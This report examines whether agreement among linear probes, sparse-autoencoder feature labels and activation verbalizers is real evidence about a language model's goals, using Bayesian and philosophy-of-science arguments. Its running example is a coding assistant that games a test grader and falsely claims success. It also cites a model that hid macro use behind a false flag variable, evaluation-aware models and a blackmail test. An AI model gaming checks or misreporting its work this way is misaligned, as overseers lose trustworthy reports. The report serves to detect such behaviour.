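# Do self-explanations, probes and feature labels corroborate one another? Agreement between interpretability methods as evidence about a model's goals

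## What do self-explanations, probes and feature labels each measure?

Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained neural network represents and how it uses those representations. This is hard for large language models because training sets their billions of numerical weights and can produce tendencies that the developers never intended. Researchers have roughly three ways to find out what such a model represents or what goals it has. They can ask the model. They can fit a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal state. Or they can break that state into parts with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and read the short text label for each part. Researchers often treat agreement among the three as corroboration, but how much it is worth depends on what each method measures, and they measure rather different things.

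The rest of this report uses an invented example. A company trains a coding assistant partly with a grader, a program that runs tests on the assistant's code and rewards code that passes. A user asks the assistant to fix a function that sorts invoices by date. The assistant returns code that recognises the few invoices in the test file and sorts only those, and it reports that the function now works. The developers suspect that the model aims to satisfy its grader rather than its user. This suspicion is a goal reading, meaning a claim that a model is pursuing a particular aim.

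Real models have come close to this. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a training transcript of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. The model was told to do a task without macros, but it used one and set a variable called No_macro_used to True at the top of the script. The researchers' readings of its internal state contained reasoning about a grader that did not appear in its visible output.

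### Activations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes an activation for each token, which is a vector $h$ of $d$ numbers. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), which traces probe directions back through a model's computation, $d$ is 2,304.

A single entry of the vector rarely means much on its own. Models seem to represent far more concepts than the vector has entries by giving each concept a direction (a particular mixture of entries) and letting the directions overlap. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a survey of ways to put model internals into words, gives this overlap as the reason one neuron often responds to unrelated inputs. The methods below therefore look for directions or pass the whole vector to another network.

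### Linear probes

A linear probe is a direction in activation space that a researcher fits for one concept. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained small classifiers on the layers of image-recognition networks without altering the networks. The classifiers did better at deeper layers. On the image network ResNet-50, the error rate fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last layer they probed. A later layer cannot hold more information about the image than the earlier layers it is computed from, so a probe's accuracy measures how easily a linear classifier can extract the information, which increases with depth.

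The simplest recipe in current use needs no optimisation. Collect activations from texts where the concept is present and from texts where it is absent, average each set, and subtract:

$$w = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

The score of a new activation $h$ is the dot product $w \cdot h$, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Suppose activations had only two entries, with averages $\mu^{+} = (3, 1)$ and $\mu^{-} = (1, 2)$. Then $w = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-} = (2, -1)$, and a new activation $(4, 1)$ scores $2 \times 4 - 1 \times 1 = 7$. To turn the score into a yes or no, the researcher needs a threshold. A common choice, used in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, is the midpoint between the average scores of the two sets. Here the averages are 5 and 0, so the threshold is 2.5, and the new activation's score is well above it.

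*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) proposed this mean-difference probe for true and false statements. The usual alternative, logistic regression, finds the boundary that best separates the two sets, which can tilt the direction away from the concept to reduce interference from an overlapping feature. The two probes classified about equally well. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) also found similar performance on medical questions, with average scores of .724 for mean-difference probes and .721 for logistic ones, where the score is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. But in the 2023 paper, adding the two directions to a model's activations had very different effects. In a 13-billion-parameter model, with probes fitted on statements about cities, the mean-difference direction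 moved the model 77% of the way to treating false statements as true, and the logistic direction moved it 13%. A good classification score therefore doesn't show whether the model uses the direction.

Whoever builds a probe supplies its labelled examples, and the number of examples varies widely. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* used 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative texts per concept. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which looks for an internal sign that a model thinks it is being tested, used 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, one framed as an evaluation and the other as ordinary use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) drew the same kind of contrast from six datasets at each of 80 layers, which gave 480 probes for nominally one concept. It compared them with simple baselines, such as a classifier that uses only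 prompt length.

A probe's results also depend on which tokens it reads. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* applied its probes to the last token of the prompt, which worked for five of its six models. On the sixth, the probe performed near chance at most layers, so the researchers also averaged its score over all the prompt's tokens. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) defines its baseline linear probe as this kind of average.

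A probe score measures how far an activation lies along the direction that separated two sets of text. The probe's label is the researcher's guess at what distinguishes those sets. *The Geometry of Truth* acknowledges that its probes cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed", because all its statements were uncontroversial. In the same paper, a 13-billion-parameter model separated true from false "larger than" statements along one direction and "smaller than" statements along the opposite one, so a probe fitted only on "larger than" statements would tend to get the "smaller than" statements backwards.

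### Sparse autoencoders and feature labels

A probe finds only the concept that somebody thought to look for. An SAE needs no such list. It is a small network that learns, without labels, to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation into feature strengths, and its decoder turns the strengths back into an approximate activation:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

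Here $f$ is a list with one entry per feature, often tens of thousands of them, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in activation space. A feature is one such direction together with the strength $f_i$ at which it is active. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ over a very large number of activations to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

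The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is proportional to the total feature strength, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active at once but makes the reconstruction less accurate. Designers usually hold the decoder's columns to a fixed length, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the columns to compensate. Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ strongest features for each activation.

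This loss has no term for meaning, so training produces only a numbered list of directions. Labeling them is a separate step, and a language model now does most of it. The method began with neurons. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 label every neuron of the older model GPT-2 XL, and researchers soon applied the procedure to SAE features. They run a large body of text through the model and the SAE, collect the passages where a feature is most active, and ask a language model what those passages have in common. The answer, a phrase like "legal clauses", becomes the feature label.

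Researchers score a label by testing whether it predicts the feature's behaviour. In the method that Bills and colleagues introduced, a second language model, the simulator, sees only the label and a new text and guesses how active the feature will be on each token. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the true activations. Most early labels scored poorly, and Feldhus and Kopf report that only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons reached 0.8. This result may not hold for SAE features, since SAEs were built partly because single neurons mix several meanings. Methods that take less compute use yes-or-no judgements. In detection, a model judges whether a text would activate the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether the highlighted words in a text are the ones that activate it.

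Feldhus and Kopf warn that a high score may reflect the simulator's own skill at spotting patterns as much as the quality of the label. The label also changes with the prompt and the model used to write it, and it is often too broad. It summarises the texts that activate a feature, so a label of "unit tests" describes the feature's inputs. Researchers test the feature's effect on the model's behaviour separately, by turning the feature up and watching the output.

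### Self-reports and activation verbalizers

Self-explanation covers two methods that are easy to confuse because both produce sentences. In a self-report, the researcher asks the model a direct question and reads the reply. The developers of the invoice assistant could ask it, right after its answer, what it had been trying to achieve. The model has the whole conversation in its context when it replies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider self-reports as a way to detect whether a model believes it is being tested, and see two weaknesses. When asked, the model can combine cues that it had not combined while it was working, so its report may describe a conclusion that played no part in the behaviour. The method also relies on the model's honesty, which is in doubt when developers suspect it of fooling its grader.

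An activation verbalizer is a copy of the model that researchers have trained further, partly on text from other language models, to put activations into words. The two main kinds take different inputs and produce different outputs.

An activation oracle takes in one or more activations together with a question, and gives out an answer. The idea goes back to a 2024 method called LatentQA. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened the training to many kinds of question. Their prompt to the oracle contains the number of the layer that the activations came from, a row of placeholder tokens, and the question, for instance "Is this a positive sentiment?" At an early layer of the oracle, the software adds each borrowed activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at one placeholder, after scaling it to the same length:

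$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

From there the oracle runs like any language model and writes its answer. One test used models that had learned to steer a user towards guessing a secret word without saying it. The oracle received activations from a conversation where the word did not appear, and it named the word 21% of the time. The best earlier interpretability technique did so 4% of the time.

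A natural language autoencoder takes a single activation as input, without a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built theirs from two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives the activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes four or five short snippets of description. The second, the reconstructor, receives only that text and outputs a vector. They trained the pair to make this vector match the original activation, so the text has to contain the information required to reconstruct it. Their versions explained 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance in the activations, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect copy.

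An answer to a researcher's question is weaker evidence than a description produced without one. If a researcher asks an oracle whether the model takes the user for a Russian speaker, the question suggests an answer, and the oracle may guess. A description that mentions Russian unprompted is harder to dismiss as a guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got such descriptions when they studied an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions led them to faulty training data.

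Both kinds can also produce claims that the activation does not support. In its account of the oracle work, Anthropic gives the example of a model that has noticed several things about a user without concluding that the user is Irish. An oracle could draw that conclusion itself, and the researcher would credit it to the model. This risk is smaller for probes and SAEs because they are simpler, though they miss anything the model does not store along a direction. The autoencoder's descriptions also contain false statements. Given a text on Korean historical records, one named a specific chronicle that the text did not contain. The theme was right, as is typical, and the researchers advise looking for themes that recur over several tokens.

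### Matching a score, a list and a sentence

Suppose the developers of the invoice assistant now run all three methods on its reply. The results might look like this.

| Method | What the developers do | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Fit a direction on 200 pairs of coding transcripts (code that games a check, code that does the job) and score the last token of the reply | 3.2, with a threshold of 1.5 |
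| SAE with feature labels | List the most active features on the same token | "unit tests and assertions" (8.3); "meeting a stated requirement" (5.1); "overstated claims of success" (2.2) |
| Self-explanation (here an activation verbalizer) | Have the verbalizer describe the same activation | "Reply written to look correct to whoever checks it" |

A probe score, a list of labelled features and a self-explanation can agree only after someone turns each into a verdict on the same claim, here that the model aims to satisfy its grader. Each conversion involves a choice. The probe's verdict depends on the threshold. None of the three feature labels mentions a grader or an aim, so the reader must decide whether tests, requirements and overstated success together indicate that aim, and whether a strength of 2.2 is high enough to count. The self-explanation refers to "whoever checks it", which could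 mean the user.

A person or a language model usually does this matching, and either can make errors. To find out whether Claude Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues drew 50 random tokens from each transcript, had the verbalizer describe each one, and had a language model grade every description. One positive among the 50 marked the whole transcript as aware. They found the grading instructions hard to write, because a description of an exam question's format looks much like a description of the model knowing it is sitting an exam. Two of the researchers then graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 97%, which is reassuring about the grader. The rule that one positive is enough is less rigorous, and they call it arbitrary.

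Matching a description to features is even harder. The same researchers compared their verbalizer's claims with active SAE features and generally found strong agreement, but they could not measure it precisely because the claims were often much more specific than the broad concepts that features capture. Features can also be too narrow to reveal a model's goal. The researchers audited a model organism, a model that others had deliberately trained to exploit known errors in the system that scored it. They found SAE features for particular quirks, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the aim behind them, so an auditor with only that list would have had to infer the aim.

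Two methods can also disagree because they examine different parts of the text, even when each is right about the part it examined. In a safety test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that the scenario seemed staged, but the verbalizer's measure was lower than the count of these statements. The sampled tokens mostly missed the short passage containing the statement, and descriptions of tokens right beside it did not mention it either.

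### Construct, convergent validity, discriminant validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed, because nobody can observe a person's anxiety directly and check a questionnaire against it. They call such an attribute a construct, which Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, define as a postulated attribute that test performance is assumed to reflect. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, require any measure of a construct to have both convergent and discriminant validity. Convergent validity is the degree to which different methods of measuring the same thing give the same result, and discriminant validity is the degree to which a measure of one thing does not also follow measures of different things. The matrix in their title is a table of correlations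 used to test for both.

"Aims to satisfy its grader" is a construct in this sense. The table above can provide evidence of convergence on it, once someone has done the matching, but not of discrimination, because it covers only one model, one reply and one claim. Campbell and Fiske treat every test as a combination of a trait and a procedure, so part of any score comes from the procedure. They report cases where psychologists rejected a test because it correlated too strongly with tests of something else.

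The verbalizer study applied its procedure to 50 transcripts of ordinary work with Anthropic's coding tool, and the procedure flagged two as cases where the model believed it was being tested. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the procedure may have responded to the topic rather than to a belief. If a probe, a feature list and a verbalizer all respond to talk of tests, they would agree as closely on the invoice assistant as on an honest assistant whose user had asked for help writing tests.

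## Why should agreement between methods count as evidence, and when does it not?

Agreement between methods is evidence that the invoice assistant aims to satisfy its grader only if the methods would be less likely to agree without that aim. How much less likely depends on whether the methods make their mistakes independently, which probability theory defines exactly.

### Conditional independence

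Let $H$ be the claim that the assistant aims to satisfy its grader, and let $A$ and $B$ be a "yes" to that claim from two methods. The methods are conditionally independent if

$$P(A \,\&\, B \mid H) = P(A \mid H)\,P(B \mid H)$$
$$P(A \,\&\, B \mid \neg H) = P(A \mid \neg H)\,P(B \mid \neg H)$$

where $\neg H$ means that the claim is false. In words, someone who already knows whether the claim is true learns nothing about one method's verdict from the other's. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, add that each verdict must support the claim by itself. They prove that two verdicts which meet all these conditions support the claim more together than either does alone.

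Conditionally independent methods still tend to agree, because the verdicts of both depend on the truth. Suppose that 10% of assistants like this one have the aim, and that each method returns a yes on 80% of the assistants that have it (the hit rate) and 20% of those that don't (the false-alarm rate). Each method then returns a yes 26% of the time overall. If one method has returned a yes, the chance that a second, conditionally independent method also does is 38%. So a high rate of agreement doesn't settle whether two methods share their errors. Finding that out requires knowing which verdicts were wrong.

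Methods that work in completely different ways can still fail the condition. A probe computes a dot product and a verbalizer writes sentences, yet the same passage in a transcript can set off both. Suppose a fifth of the assistants without the aim are doing tasks full of talk about tests, and both methods return a yes on exactly those. Each method then has a false-alarm rate of 0.2. If their errors were independent, both would give false alarms on 4% of the assistants without the aim, but here both do so on 20%. If each method detects the aim 80% of the time and their misses are independent, both return a yes on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the assistants that have it. Two yeses are then 0.64/0.20 = 3.2 times as likely with the aim as without it, which makes them weaker evidence than a single yes, which is 4 times as likely.

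Stegenga and Menon construct a case in which the loss is worse. A detective has a list of murder suspects, half of them from La Jolla. The murderer left a blond hair and type A blood. Among the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood, against 40% and 40% of the others, so either clue alone raises the probability that the murderer comes from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, against 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to 33%. The hair test and the blood test share no machinery. Stegenga and Menon admit the case is contrived and don't claim such cases are common.

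### Three yeses

The ratios above are Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the starting odds of the claim by the Bayes factor gives the updated odds. A starting probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. One yes has a Bayes factor of 0.8/0.2 = 4, which raises the odds to 4 to 9, a probability of 31%.

If three methods are conditionally independent, their factors multiply to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. The odds become 64 to 9, so three fairly weak methods together raise the probability from 10% to 88%. The 88% is valid only under conditional independence, because the multiplication requires it.

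### One reading repeated

Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the three verdicts are really one. Some phrase in the transcript might drive all of them, for example, so that the methods just repeat a single shared reading. Let that reading be as good as one ordinary method, with a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2. Three yeses can then come about in two ways, and the Bayes factor has to include both:

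$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.8^3}{0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.2^3} = \frac{0.598}{0.0656} \approx 9.1$$

The factor has dropped from 64 to 9.1 and the probability from 88% to 50%. More methods don't repair this.

| Methods, all returning a yes | Bayes factor if independent | Bayes factor with a 30% chance of a shared reading | Probability of the claim (shared-reading case) | Chance that the yeses are one shared reading |
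|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 31% | 30% |
| 2 | 16 | 7.8 | 46% | 53% |
| 3 | 64 | 9.1 | 50% | 66% |
| 4 | 256 | 8.6 | 49% | 72% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 7.8 | 46% | 77% |
| 10 | about 1 million | 5.3 | 37% | 91% |

A fourth yes lowers the factor to 8.6 because it is slightly more likely if the claim is false than if it is true. If the claim is false, the first three yeses almost certainly came from a shared misreading, since three separate false alarms are rare. The fourth method would then repeat the misreading, so the chance of another yes is 93%. If the claim is true, the three yeses may well have been separate hits, and a separate fourth method misses a fifth of the time, so the chance of another yes is 88%. As the number of methods grows, $0.8^n$ and $0.2^n$ both shrink towards zero and only the shared-reading terms remain. The factor therefore approaches 0.8/0.2 = 4, the same as for one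 method.

A dissenting verdict can strengthen the case for a yes. If three methods return a yes and a fourth returns a no, they can't all be repeating one reading. The factor is then 4 × 4 × 4 ÷ 4 = 16, compared with 8.6 for four yeses, and the probability is 64%. This calculation assumes, for simplicity, that either all the methods share a reading or none do. If two of them could share a reading while the others did not, the dissent would help less.

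*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) worked out the general effect. In one example, archaeologists test whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy, using a trace element that marks British clay. The test is wrong 30% of the time, except on the 1% of pots whose makers added the element on purpose. Those pots test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. Confidence in a British origin peaks at five positive tests in a row, then sinks back towards 50%, because a longer unbroken run suggests that the element was added on purpose.

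Gunn and colleagues then applied the calculation to police line-ups, using error rates from an experiment in which 52% of eyewitnesses picked out the culprit and an innocent suspect had about a 13% chance of being chosen. Suppose one line-up in a hundred is so badly run that 90% of witnesses choose the suspect regardless of guilt. Starting from even odds, no number of unanimous witnesses can then raise the probability of guilt to 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is this bad, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues think this gives a sound basis to a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if all 23 judges voted to condemn.

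Their failure state differs from the shared reading because a rigged line-up has no connection with guilt, so confidence falls all the way back to the prior. A shared reading does carry some information, so the factor falls back only to 4. They also consider a failure that leaves a test inaccurate but still useful. Confidence then dips and climbs again, because each further result adds a little evidence. Methods that repeat one reading add no further evidence, so confidence does not climb again.

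### The effective number of methods

A simpler way to allow for dependence is to ask how many fully independent methods would carry as much evidence as the ones in hand. Suppose each of $n$ methods gives a numerical score equal to the true value plus an error. All the errors have variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two methods have correlation $r$, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the methods always err together. The average of the $n$ scores then has error variance

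$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (n-1)\,r\bigr]$$

With $m$ independent methods it would be $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives the effective number of methods:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

With three methods, the effective number is 2.1 when the correlation $r$ is 0.2, 1.5 when it is 0.5, and 1.2 when it is 0.8. As the number of methods $n$ grows, the effective number approaches $1/r$, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a hundred methods provide less evidence than two independent ones. The effective number also gives a rough Bayes factor. If the errors are normally distributed and the average score would give a factor of 4 from a single method, three methods with $r = 0.5$ give a factor of $4^{1.5} = 8$.

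The formula overstates the evidence when the verdicts are unanimous. In the shared-reading model the errors have a correlation of exactly 0.3, which gives 1.9 effective methods and a factor of about 13, but the true factor was 9.1. The formula uses only the average dependence, so it doesn't reflect that a shared reading always produces unanimous verdicts. The effective number also never falls when a method is added, while the factors in the table do. The formula is best treated as a rough upper limit, and $r$ has to be measured, as researchers have begun to do for language models that act as judges.

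### The case for robustness

Philosophers of science call a result robust if several different means of detection give it, and they have argued for decades about what robustness is worth. The modern discussion owes most to Wimsatt's *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), which opens with the philosopher Charles Peirce's remark that reasoning should resemble a cable of many slender fibres, not a chain that fails at its weakest link. Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* sets out Wimsatt's proof of the idea. Suppose $n$ means of detection all give a result, and each errs with probability $p$, independently of the others. If the result is wrong, all of them have failed, and the probability of that is $p^n$. Since $p$ is less than 1, each added means of detection makes a joint failure less likely.

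As before, multiplying the three false-alarm rates of 0.2 gives a probability of 0.008 that all three methods raise a false alarm. The probability that the claim is false was higher, at 12% in the example, because it also depends on the low prior. Wimsatt requires only "at least partial independence", which makes his view more defensible than the formula alone. He also seems to have coined "pseudorobustness" for agreement that comes from a shared source of error.

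How far partial independence goes can be seen in a calculation by Gunn and colleagues about prime numbers, which many encryption systems rely on. A standard test wrongly passes a composite number at most a quarter of the time, so $k$ runs should all be fooled with a probability of at most $4^{-k}$. After 64 runs that is $2^{-128}$, a level cryptographers accept. But a stray memory error can flip one bit of the program so that it passes every number. Gunn and colleagues put the chance of this at $p_f = 2.6 \times 10^{-13}$ over a month, and the probability of a false pass becomes

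$$4^{-k}(1 - p_f) + p_f$$

Only the first term shrinks with each run. After about 21 runs, the memory error is the larger risk, and further runs barely help. Wimsatt's $p^n$ also falls as methods are added, but only to a floor set by whatever can make them all fail together. For the three methods with a 30% chance of a shared reading, the floor is 0.06.

### When less varied evidence confirms more

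If independence is valuable, varied evidence should confirm a claim more than repetitive evidence does. Philosophers call this the variety-of-evidence thesis. Bovens and Hartmann (2002) showed in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* that it can fail.

In their model, a hypothesis makes some observable consequence likely, and an instrument reports whether the consequence holds. A reliable instrument is always right, while an unreliable one is a randomizer, which gives positive reports at a fixed rate whether or not the consequence holds. They compare two positive reports from one instrument with one positive report from each of two separate instruments. Each report, taken alone, is equally strong evidence.

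In one of their examples, the hypothesis has a prior probability of 50%. The consequence has a 90% probability if the hypothesis is true and 10% if it is false. Each instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one gives a yes at random 20% of the time. Two yeses from a single instrument raise the probability of the hypothesis to 80%, while one yes from each of two instruments raises it to 77%.

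Two yeses from one instrument can support a hypothesis more than one yes from each of two instruments, because repeated yeses are also evidence that the instrument is reliable. If an unreliable instrument returns a yes at random 20% of the time, it returns two in a row only 4% of the time, so two yeses raise the chance that a single instrument is reliable from 20% to 76%. With two instruments, the chance for each rises only to 46%. In general, one instrument gives more support when $(1-a)(1-r) > \tfrac{1}{2}$, where $a$ is the rate at which an unreliable instrument returns a yes and $r$ is the prior chance that an instrument is reliable. This holds only when the instrument is probably unreliable and would seldom return a yes if it were.

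Bovens and Hartmann also found that a second yes can lower confidence in a hypothesis when one instrument reports on two different consequences of it. The effect is strongest if the instrument is probably unreliable, an unreliable instrument usually returns a yes, and the consequences are unlikely even if the hypothesis is true. The second yes is then mostly evidence that the instrument returns a yes to everything, as a language model that grades descriptions too leniently would.

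Their main result carries over less well to interpretability methods, because it assumes that unreliable sources answer at random. Repetition exposes a randomizer because its answers vary, but a probe with a badly chosen direction gives the same score every time it reads the same activation, so rerunning it doesn't test whether the direction is right. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, replaced the randomizers with systematically biased sources and found that the thesis holds again, although degrees of independence complicate the result. According to Claveau and Grenier's summary of that work, varied evidence does worse only when the sources are very likely to be unreliable.

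Activation verbalizers fall somewhere between the two cases. If their false details vary from token to token, checking for recurring themes is useful. But a verbalizer that mislabels talk of tests as a goal would make the same error on every token, and the recurring theme would look like confirmation.

### What independence requires

Stegenga and Menon argue that agreement between methods counts as evidence when the evidence from each method is conditionally independent. Many philosophers instead treat evidence as independent if it comes from different materials, theories or, in Ian Hacking's phrase about microscopes, "unrelated chunks of physics". Stegenga and Menon argue that these differences are not enough, and their historical cases show how methods that use different instruments can share an unnoticed step.

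During the 1950s and 1960s, cell biologists believed they had found a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome. They saw it under electron and light microscopes, and biochemists purified it and tried to work out what it did. But the evidence relied on a shared technique for preparing the samples. Most scientists now think the mesosome was an artifact, partly because microscopists developed new ways of fixing bacteria.

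Methods that share a weakness can still agree on the right answer. In 1944 Avery, MacLeod and McCarty offered six lines of evidence that a substance able to transform one type of bacterium into another was DNA, including its chemical composition, its absorption of ultraviolet light and its response to various enzymes. Critics replied that all six used the same purified extract, which could have contained up to 5% protein without anyone detecting it, and that the protein might have caused the transformation. The criticism was fair, but the substance was DNA. When methods share a possible source of error, their agreement is weaker evidence, though the claim is no less likely than it was at the start.

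The activation is such a bottleneck for the invoice assistant, because the developers read the probe score, the feature list and the verbalizer's sentence from one token of one reply. But Stegenga and Menon say that methods can safely share a theory that is beyond serious doubt, such as wave optics for microscopes. All three methods rely on the software copying activations correctly, which is a safe assumption. They also rely on the disputed assumption that a pattern in the activation reflects an aim and not the topic of the conversation.

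Whether two methods are conditionally independent can also depend on the claim being tested. A probe and a verbalizer might make independent errors about whether a user is a native English speaker but correlated errors about whether the assistant aims to satisfy its grader. To check, a researcher would need to know how often both methods give a positive result when the claim is true and how often they do when it is false. Stegenga and Menon doubt that scientists can usually know this. Interpretability researchers can at least try to estimate these rates by testing the methods on model organisms.

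Even when the condition holds, agreement adds no support beyond the product of the separate Bayes factors. Stegenga and Menon deny that diverse evidence gives a hypothesis the special boost many philosophers have claimed. Agreement is also not always the best thing to look for. Stegenga and Menon cite Robert Hudson's argument that biologists stopped believing in the mesosome more because they trusted one kind of evidence over the rest than because varied evidence converged. A simple calculation supports Hudson's point. One method with a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 has a Bayes factor of 9, practically the same as three unanimous methods with a 30% chance of a shared reading.

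### Ruling out rival explanations

Agreement has a more modest benefit even when the methods aren't fully independent. *Robust Evidence and Secure Evidence Claims* (Staley, 2004) separates the strength of evidence from its security, and argues that agreement can add security because assumptions about a testing procedure may be false. If the developers fear that they chose their 200 labelled pairs badly, agreement from a verbalizer that never used those pairs protects them against that particular fault.

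Schupbach bases an account on protection of this kind. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains of one plant jiggling in water. He suspected that their unusual shape was responsible, so he tried the pollen of other plants, and those grains moved too. Another possibility was that a vital force in living matter moved them, but when Brown tried powdered minerals, they also moved. Decades later the physicist Jean Perrin concluded that movements inside the liquid were the cause.

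These experiments fail the test of conditional independence. Two of them might use the same water, lighting and way of suspending the grains. If Perrin was wrong and a vital force was at work, motion in one kind of pollen makes motion in the next kind more likely, so the results are not independent when the claim is false, as the test requires. Brown's experiments were still useful, and Schupbach argues that this is because each useful experiment eliminated a rival explanation. In his sense, a new result discriminates between the favoured claim and a surviving rival if the claim would strongly explain getting the result and the rival would strongly explain not getting it.

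Suppose, with invented numbers, that after tests on several kinds of pollen Perrin's explanation has a probability of 30%, the vital force 50%, and everything else 20%. Another kind of pollen then moves, and the probabilities don't change because all the explanations predicted it. When stone dust also moves, the vital force drops to zero because it predicted that the dust would stay still. If motion had an even chance under the unnamed alternatives, Perrin's explanation rises to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10) = 75%. Schupbach proves that the gain is larger the more plausible the eliminated rival was and the better it had fitted the earlier results.

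Ruling out a rival explanation supports a claim less straightforwardly when both can be true. The invoice assistant could aim to satisfy its grader and also be in a conversation full of talk about tests, so ruling out the talk also rules out some of the ways the claim could be true. Schupbach argues that the claim still normally gains support, because until the rival is ruled out, it explains the agreement by itself and the agreement gives little reason to favour the claim.

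Stegenga and Menon are closer to Schupbach than they first appear, because they treat conditional independence as sufficient but not necessary for agreement to add support. Schupbach objects that scientists seldom have conditional independence and don't rely on it. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) examines the limits of Schupbach's account for agreement between theoretical models, though a probe and a verbalizer are closer to instruments than to theoretical models.

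### Three methods, one model

Schupbach's account fits the three interpretability methods best. Wimsatt's argument requires methods whose failures are at least partly independent, and methods that read the same activation may have very little independence. Bovens and Hartmann's surprising result depends on instruments that fail at random, which probes don't. Stegenga and Menon identify the danger correctly, but the developers can't check their condition on the invoice assistant itself. The developers can, however, list the rival explanations of the agreement and check whether each new result would also be expected under any of them.

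This changes what they should do next. Suppose three methods have returned a yes, and they suspect that talk of tests produced all three. A fourth method applied to the same reply would probably return a yes whether or not they are right. It would be more useful to run the original probe on an honest assistant whose user asked for help writing tests. If talk of tests were responsible, the probe should return a yes there too, so a no would count against that explanation.

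In the shared-reading model, if such controls cut the chance of a shared reading from 30% to 5%, the Bayes factor for the three original yes answers rises from 9.1 to 30, and the probability of the claim rises from 50% to 77%. Adding a fourth agreeing method instead would lower that probability from 50% to 49%.

Elimination can't rule out an explanation nobody has thought of. In the pollen example, the unnamed alternatives still have a quarter of the probability after the stone dust has moved. Physicists had most of a century to think of alternatives to Perrin's explanation, longer than anyone has had to think about the goals of language models. Developers should therefore probably set aside a larger share of the probability for unnamed alternatives.

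## Do the methods take their labels from the same source?

The methods may agree because their labels come from the same source, which developers can usually check. A person or a language model chose the words in a probe's name, a feature's label and a verbalizer's sentence, and the builders of each method usually document who chose them. If one language model supplied the words for all three, their agreement about the invoice assistant might be little stronger as evidence than a single reading.

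### Where the words come from

The developers fitted their probe on 200 pairs of coding transcripts. They could have written these by hand, but researchers often use a language model, which can write or sort hundreds of transcripts in minutes. In that case, the probe learns to separate what that model treated as gaming a check from what it treated as honest work.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a language model in a similar way. To test whether their verbalizer's measure of test awareness would fall on more realistic tests, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations. A separate Claude grader often judged the new versions more realistic. The measure was equal or lower on the new versions of all eleven, though several of the differences were within noise. The model under study was Claude Opus 4.6, so Claude models rewrote the prompts, judged their realism and were the subject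 of the tests.

Language models also write most feature labels. Many researchers download theirs from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE features with labels, so separate projects can contain the same labeling mistakes.

Activation oracles learn from pairs of questions and answers. In one widely used dataset, the answer comes from an instruction in the conversation, such as to construct a paradox about quantum mechanics, and the oracle has to recover it from activations. The wording of the question also matters. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles on this data, simple rewordings of a question raised or lowered test scores by about 10%. A natural language autoencoder receives no question, but its verbalizer first learns to imitate summaries that another model wrote.

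| Step | Linear probe | Feature labels | Activation verbalizer |
|---|---|---|---|
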